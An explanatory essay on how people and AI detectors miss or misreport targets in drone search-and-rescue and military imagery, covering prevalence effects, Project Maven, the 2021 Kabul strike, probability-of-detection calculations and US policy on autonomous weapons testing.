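People miss more targets when targets are rare. After many empty images, they tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* tested whether people search more carefully when a camera is filming them. Among the 97 people analyzed, filming lowered the miss rate slightly (partial eta squared of 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the frequency of targets had a much larger effect (0.62). Reminding operators that someone will review their work is therefore unlikely to prevent most of these misses.

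Aerial photographs are hard to search even without automation. In *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, participants missed many targets, especially small ones and those far from the centre of the picture. They were also more likely to mark a wrong object when a picture contained few targets. The researchers suggest that participants expected to find more and mistook other objects for them. Depending on what people expect, few targets can lead to false reports as well as misses. A rescue team convinced that the missing person is in a certain valley might likewise mistake other objects for the person.

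Most experiments with automated aids probably underestimate how often people miss rare targets. In the virtual drone flights, 40% of the objects were targets, and 60% of the images in the T experiments contained a target. In a real search, such as the one for Patricia Wu-Murad, the missing person may not appear in any of the images.

### Does showing more information help?

One promising change is to let people search before they see the software's marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compares several ways of presenting marks on X-rays. Viewers missed 21% of the tumours when they used the marks to confirm their own search, and 32% when they used the marks interactively. These results came from separate experiments with 39 people in total. False alarms did not differ significantly between the two methods, but a moderate difference could easily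 go undetected in a study of this size.

A rescue team could do something similar with recorded video by first watching it without the detection boxes. This would take much longer, and during a live flight the drone might have moved on before the boxes appeared.

Showing the detector's confidence is simpler, but it helps only if the scores are well calibrated for the place and night of the flight. If the detector mistakes a warm boulder for a person and gives it a high score, an operator might trust the detection more than if no score were shown.

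Highlighting what an AI has found can also mislead people about how well it works. Müller showed participants sequences of ten images from railway scenes, with red highlights over the people that a simulated AI had detected. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. Their ratings depended most on how close the people were to the tracks, although participants had been told that the AI could not take this into account, so they were partly judging how dangerous the scene was. A drone operator might likewise lose trust in a detector after it misses one person near a cliff, but overlook a dozen misses in a safe meadow that are better evidence of its recall.

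User satisfaction with a system is not evidence that it works either. Participants in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reported a lower workload with an AI assistant than without one, and rated their trust in it highly. Lower workload is useful, but trust helps only to the extent that the assistant is reliable. Müller cites a 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues in which a detector's mistakes made people perform worse without reducing their trust in it.

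No published experiment appears to have tested whether a warning about poor light or image quality makes drone operators search more carefully. Operators might learn to ignore such a warning if it appeared too often, as they do with other false alarms.

### Maven compared with soldiers

Project Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video and later added satellite images. According to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's figure could fall to 30% when there was snow or cloud in the image, or when it searched for a new type of object.

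The Kyiv Independent repeats these figures but credits them to Bloomberg, so it does not confirm them, and it mentions only snow as the cause of the fall to 30%. Bloomberg does not say how many images the comparison used, how often Maven reported a tank that wasn't there, or how well soldiers did in snow. The figures therefore don't show that snow affects the software more than people. Domain shift is a likely cause of the decline, since much of the military's imagery came from the Middle East, but thick cloud would also prevent people from seeing a tank.

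The comparison also leaves out how accurate soldiers were when they used Maven. If they always accepted its answers, their accuracy would fall from 84% to 60%. If they accepted its correct answers and overruled its wrong ones, they could be more accurate than either soldiers or Maven alone. Knowing which is closer to what happens would be more useful than separate scores for soldiers and software.

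In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) reports that more than half of the system's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Yet during one raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the people watching the video had seen. A detector with many false alarms can still be valuable if people have time to check each detection.

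Operators may have less time to check detections than they used to. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In the war in Ukraine, the corps passed on as many as 267 possible targets in a day with Maven's help, or about one every five and a half minutes. According to GZERO Media (2026), the system can now process 5,000 targets a day, or about one every 17 seconds, up from about 1,000 a day before it included large language models. Manson warns that people are losing the ability to verify the results. These rates are evidence of time pressure, but they don't show how many people shared the work or how many errors they missed.

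### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children, all civilians. US forces had watched a car for eight hours and concluded that its occupants were about to attack the airport. Three days earlier, an attack had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were coming.

People made the mistake by misinterpreting what they saw, not a detector. Kraus reports that Maven played no part in the strike. The Defense Department's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) states that the assessment came mainly from how people interpreted intelligence and the movements of the car and its occupants. The car and its occupants were real but posed no threat.

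Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the review and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. He found no violation of law. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Observers who think a driver is planning an attack can mistake an ordinary stop for preparation, and they may grow more confident over eight hours of watching without ever testing that belief.

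The team also misjudged who was near the car. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, but the people carrying out the strike did not recognise it. Said later found it in the same data. "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks," he told reporters, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. But extra time may explain only part of the difference, because Said also knew that children had died and had a reason to look for them.

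A member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. A detector might have drawn attention to a child in those last two minutes. But it would not have corrected the mistaken belief about the car, because it would have been right to label the car "vehicle" and the people "person". The review instead recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions, and a reassessment of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

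### Can a person in the loop correct the machine?

Many systems leave the final decision to a person as a safeguard. For example, the casualty-assessment system by Ahmad and colleagues supports a medic's judgement instead of replacing it. But a person can correct the machine only if they have independent information, enough time and some visible sign of an error.

A separate search of the original video, or a view from another direction, gives an operator evidence that the detector has not already selected. A second person looking at the same screen does not provide independent information. The simulated teams in virtual reality had eight members, but all of them had seen the same wrong marker. An operator who receives only a point on a map or a small image cropped around the detection has even less to check it against.

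Operators need time to judge what they see, but time alone does not prevent mistakes. The virtual reality participants had 2.5 seconds for each object and followed many wrong markers. In Kabul, people watched for eight hours and still misinterpreted what they saw. Extra time helps most when operators use it to look for evidence against what they currently believe.

A false box meets the last condition, but a miss does not, so the operator still has to search the unmarked parts of the picture. This uses up much of the time the detector was meant to save. In the search for Wu-Murad, the detector marked something in only about 7% of the frames. An operator who checked those frames could correct its false alarms, but anyone it had missed completely would have been in the other 93%.

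## When should an operator rely on a detection, or on an empty screen?

An empty screen makes it less likely that someone is in the area, but sometimes only by a trivial amount. Let p be the chance, before the flight, that the missing person is there. Let r be the recall, meaning here the chance that the search finds a person who is there. The screen can stay empty because the person is there and the search misses them, which has a probability of p(1 − r), or because nobody is there, which has a probability of 1 − p. After an empty search, therefore,

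chance that the person is there = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

In tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, one detector found 89% of the people in clear images but only 0.3% of those in real night images. If the team starts with a 50% chance that a person is in view, an empty screen lowers that chance to about 10% at the clear-image detection rate. At the night rate, an empty screen lowers the chance only to 49.9%, so the team has learned almost nothing from the flight.

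| Chance before the flight | After an empty search, recall 0.89 | Recall 0.5 | Recall 0.2 | Recall 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 49.7% | 81.8% | 87.8% | 90.0% |

The bottom row applies when a team has a strong reason to search a place, such as a phone signal. If a good search in good light then finds no one, there is still an even chance that the person is there.

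The formula leaves out false alarms. This does not affect the result as long as they are equally likely whether or not a person is present, because they then reduce the chance of an empty screen by the same factor in both cases. But false alarms can lower r if they lead the operator to dismiss correct detections. If a detector marks 80% of people and the operator accepts 90% of the correct marks, r is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

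### Probability of detection

Search planners call r the probability of detection (POD). The mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues began the theory behind it while working on submarine hunting for the US Navy in the Second World War. A detector's recall on labelled images is not a POD, because it covers only visible people in single images and leaves out ground the camera never filmed.

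Koopman's best-known formula estimates POD from the flight:

POD = 1 − e^(−C), where C = sweep width × distance flown / area

The sweep width is usually narrower than the strip the camera films. If the strip is 60 m wide and the system finds two thirds of the people in it, the sweep width is 40 m. A drone that flies 10 km over an area of half a square kilometre then has a coverage (C) of 0.8 and a probability of detection (POD) of 55%. If the system finds only a twelfth of the people at night, the sweep width is 5 m and the same flight has a POD of 9.5%. The POD formula assumes that the flight lines cross the area at random. Evenly spaced lines overlap less and usually give a somewhat higher POD.

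A wrong POD can send the next search to the wrong place. Suppose planners think there is a 60% chance that a hiker is in a wood, a 30% chance that he is in the next valley and a 10% chance that he is somewhere else. They search the wood and find nothing. With a POD of 55%, the chance for the wood drops to 40% and the chance for the valley rises to 45%, so the team should move to the valley if both are equally easy to search. But if the flight took place at night and its POD was really 9.5%, the chances are still 58% for the wood and 32% for the valley, so a team that used the daytime figure of 55% would leave the wood too early.

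### Why a second pass may add little

Suppose a drone has a recall of 0.5 on each pass, and the chance that someone is there starts at 50%. One empty pass lowers that chance to 33%. If misses were independent from one pass to the next, three empty passes would lower it to 11%.

Suppose the drone finds everyone in the open and nobody under dense trees, and that half of all missing people lie under trees. Its average recall is still 0.5, but every pass misses the same people. The chance that someone is there despite an empty screen therefore stays at 33%, however many more passes the drone makes. Koopman's formula does not account for these repeated misses. Flying the same 10 km again doubles the coverage (C) and raises the calculated probability of detection (POD) from 55% to 80%, even if the second flight could not find anyone the first one missed.

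A repeat flight adds new evidence only to the extent that it changes whatever caused the earlier flight to miss a person, for example by taking place at dawn instead of in the evening, or by approaching from another side.

Teams can use volunteers to measure how much a second pass adds. Suppose the first pass misses 20 of 40 volunteers and the second finds only four of those 20. The second pass then has a recall of 20% for the people the first one missed, whatever its overall recall is. Two empty passes would lower a 50% chance that someone is there to 29%, instead of the 20% that two independent passes with 50% recall would give.

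### How many reports are correct?

A similar calculation can estimate how likely a detection is to be correct. Suppose software divides a flight's images into 10,000 windows, ten of which contain a person. With a recall of 90%, it detects nine of the ten. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the 9,990 empty windows, it adds about 100 false detections. About 9 of the 109 detections, or 8%, are then correct.

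In general, if q is the share of windows that contain a person and f is the false-alarm rate in empty windows,

share of reports that are correct = qr / [qr + (1 − q)f]

Because empty windows outnumber occupied ones by about a thousand to one, most reports are false even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 10,000 empty windows and 10 occupied ones, a detector with 90% recall would make about 109 reports, of which 9 (8%) would be correct. Perfect recall would raise this only to 10 of 110 (9%), while lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 9 of 19 (47%).

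Whether a detection is correct depends as much on where the drone is searching as on the detector. If the same ten people were spread over 1,000 windows and the false-alarm rate stayed at its original value, 9 of 19 reports would be correct. An identical box is therefore more likely to be correct near a phone signal than on a random hillside, provided the signal came from the missing person.

Checking reports with a different sensor can raise the share that are correct, as reducing false alarms does. Suppose a second camera confirms 80% of the correct reports and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about seven correct reports and five false ones, so 59% of the confirmed reports are correct. This works only if the second camera makes different mistakes, so a colour camera is a better check on a thermal camera than another thermal camera is.

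The check also rejects about two of the nine people the software found. An operator should therefore move unconfirmed reports down the list instead of deleting them, especially if the second sensor works poorly in the flight's conditions.

### Limits for each condition

To use these formulas, a team needs recall figures measured in conditions like those of its own search and at the confidence threshold it uses in flight. Vinaykumar and Kamasani draw three rules from their results. A system with almost no recall in some condition should not be the main search method there. Its operators should know which conditions those are, and the drone should recognise them during the flight. They do say detectors help in daylight, when the alternative in a large area is often no search at all.

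The list should also include conditions that nobody has tested. If the entry for fog is blank, the POD in fog is unknown, and a planner who has to choose a number should assume a low one. If that number is too low, the team may search some ground twice, but a number that is too high could lead it to abandon the place where the person is lying.

Darkness is among the easiest of these conditions to measure on board. The software can compare the light level with the lowest level at which the detector passed its tests, and stop reporting areas as clear when the light is below that level. The limit would have to be strict for the three detectors in the simulated tests, because their recall was 0.45 or less even with the mildest darkening.

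The drone's software should read the camera's exposure time and gain as well as a light meter, because a camera can partly make up for dim light with a longer exposure or higher gain. Digital cameras normally record both settings with each image. The software can calculate motion blur in pixels from exposure time, speed and height, and a person's size in pixels from height and focal length, then check both results against tested limits. Dust and smoke are harder to handle because measuring contrast does not show how much they affect detection.

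The operator can leave the detector on below the limit, because a box that appears in poor light may still be correct and the operator can examine it. But an empty screen is no longer evidence that nobody is there.

The team should also record the result on the search map, so that there is still a record after the operator has forgotten a warning on the screen. Here is a hypothetical example of a night's work.

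| Area | Conditions | POD in earlier trials | Reports | Entry on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | Colour camera, last daylight | 80% | None | Searched, POD 80% |
| Farmyard | Colour camera, below light limit | Under 1% | None | Unsearched |
| Pine wood | Thermal camera, night | Not tested under trees | None | Unsearched, send ground team |
| Lake shore | Thermal camera, light fog | 30% | One | Check report, search the rest again |

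A map that showed only reports would leave the first three areas looking the same.

### What a test report should contain

Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose five things that any report on a rescue detector should include, and suggest that agencies make them a condition of purchase. The table lists all five, with the questions each one leaves open.

| What to report | What a buyer can judge from it | What remains unknown |
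|---|---|---|
| Recall in each named condition, at the threshold used in flight | Where an empty screen means something | The effect of several conditions together |
| A measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as mean average precision (mAP) | Whether a lower threshold might find more people | How much extra checking it would cause |
| For blur and rain, the size of the image and of the people in pixels | Whether the result applies to another camera or height | Performance at untested sizes |
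| Precision in each condition | Whether false alarms increase, as they do in glare | Precision where people are much rarer |
| For any improvement, its effect in every condition and on real images | Whether better detection at dusk costs recall in smoke | Effects in conditions that have no real test images |

Separate figures for each condition matter because an average can hide a complete failure. At the highest severity, YOLOv11's recall on one image set ranged from 0.855 in rain to zero in low light. A buyer who saw only the average over all nine conditions, 0.36, would underestimate recall in rain and overestimate it in low light.

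The testing needs little computing power. The two researchers ran all 168 combinations of detector, image set and condition on a single consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Their software is free to use and modify, and works with other detectors. It produces the first four items in the table directly and includes tools for the fifth.

Real test flights cost much more. A team needs volunteers in known positions and must repeat the flights in each condition and at each height it wants to list. Small trials also give imprecise results. If a drone finds 16 of 20 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 58% to 92%. Even with the 337 people in one of the public image sets, a measured recall of 45.1% had an interval from 36.5% to 54.0%. A team that can afford only a few flights might do better to test its two or three most common conditions thoroughly than to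 collect an imprecise figure for every condition.

The simulated conditions can't replace such flights. They imitate how smoke and darkness affect visible light, so they can't be used to test a thermal camera. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also didn't match their severity levels to real incidents. Their list has no minimum recall, no figure for a whole search and no test of the person watching the screen. Adding the number of false alarms per minute over empty ground would help a team judge its workload.

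In small-drone tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a pilot flies to buckets fixed at different angles, lines up the camera with the target inside each one, and reads marks of decreasing size. The equipment is cheap, and different teams can build the same course and compare results. Repeating the test in dim light would show how much detail the pilot loses. But the pilot knows where the buckets are, so the results reflect the aircraft, the camera and the pilot's skill. They don't measure the chance of noticing a person whose location is unknown, or a detector's recall.

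### How much evidence does an action need?

An 8% chance that a report is correct may be enough for one action and far too little for another. Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct report, H the harm of acting on a false one, and P the chance that the report is correct. Acting does more good than harm on average if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × H, or

P > H / (H + B)

Suppose a team considers reaching an injured hiker 50 times as valuable as avoiding a wasted walk. It should then send someone whenever the chance that a report is correct exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Reports with an 8% chance of being correct are well above that threshold, though a small team can't walk to all 109 of them and would start with the most promising. If the route crosses a cliff in the dark, the harm of sending someone includes the risk to the rescuer. If the benefit were then only five times the harm,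 the chance would have to exceed about 17%, and it would make sense to look again with another camera first.

Sending a rescuer to a false report usually wastes only time, but using force on one can kill someone. The greater the possible harm, the stronger the evidence must be. For illustration, if the harm (H) were 99 times the benefit (B), the report would have to be more than 99% certain. The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians whatever the expected benefit, so a commander can't settle the matter by choosing values for B and H.

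Rescue and targeting also require different evidence. Knowing that a warm shape is a person is usually reason enough for a rescue team to go there. It does not establish that the person is a lawful target, however high the detector's recall and precision for the label "person". In the Kabul strike, people saw a real car but misjudged what its occupants were doing.

Anyone planning a strike also relies on an empty screen, because they have to judge whether civilians are nearby. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bystander is close to the target, and the system finds half of all bystanders. If it reports none, there is still an 11% chance that one is there. A rescue team that gets the same result can mark the area as unsearched and return, but searching again after a strike can't undo the harm.

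### What do the rules for armed systems require?

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). For weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, it requires "realistic" testing and enough confidence that they will work as expected in realistic surroundings, including against an enemy who adapts. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it sets no standards for rescue drones or unarmed surveillance drones.

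The directive ties the evidence it requires to the possible harm most clearly in its rules for senior review, which apply to many autonomous weapons. Before development, three senior officials must verify that there are plans to test the weapon to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that its users did not mean to attack. Before the weapon enters service, officials must verify that such testing has assessed its performance and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, input data and use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

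The directive sets no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate, and does not list conditions such as night or smoke. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but does not specify those levels. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in suggesting that the directive does not cover AI testing. The directive requires tests of whether the AI is robust and can be reprogrammed quickly, although it leaves the detailed methods to other offices. It also requires controls that give operators "transparent feedback on system status". A warning that the light has fallen below the tested limit would fit that description, although the directive does not mention one.

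Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how it is classified. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and point out possible targets. Semi-autonomous weapons still need realistic testing but not senior review. A system in which an operator quickly accepts one suggested target after another could therefore avoid the review, even if the operator had almost no evidence beyond the software's marks. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse such categories and that this can lead to dangerous oversights.

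The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Scharre (2023), a specialist in autonomous weapons, notes that this wording did not change when the department revised the directive in 2023. The Arms Control Association objects that the new text still does not define "appropriate levels", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not clarifying ambiguous parts of the old directive. Such a flexible phrase can cover many kinds of weapon, but testers cannot tell from it how much time or independent information an operator needs. The experiments with wrong markers suggest that both matter.

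The policy may soon change. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that a presidential memo requires a new version that accounts for advances in AI. According to Mondaq, the memo allowed 90 days for the update and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline was in early September 2026, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest published.

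Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon has revised its doctrine on choosing targets and now expects systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical decisions. But a person who only monitors the system may not notice a bystander the system failed to mark.

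Testing before use can't cover every new place or season, so monitoring after deployment matters too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey can't establish how common the problem is. In an earlier review of weapon testing, GAO recommended involving testers in planning, testing repeatedly during development and continuing to collect feedback from users. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would call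 for routine testing of military AI throughout its life, which the Pentagon has already committed to in its ethical principles.

Other proposals would restrict some weapons however well they perform in tests. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and organisations want lethal autonomous weapons regulated internationally or banned. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended binding international rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on the targets, area and duration of use. Measuring recall in each condition could help show whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, but the proposed ban on targeting people would apply even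 to a weapon with perfect recall.
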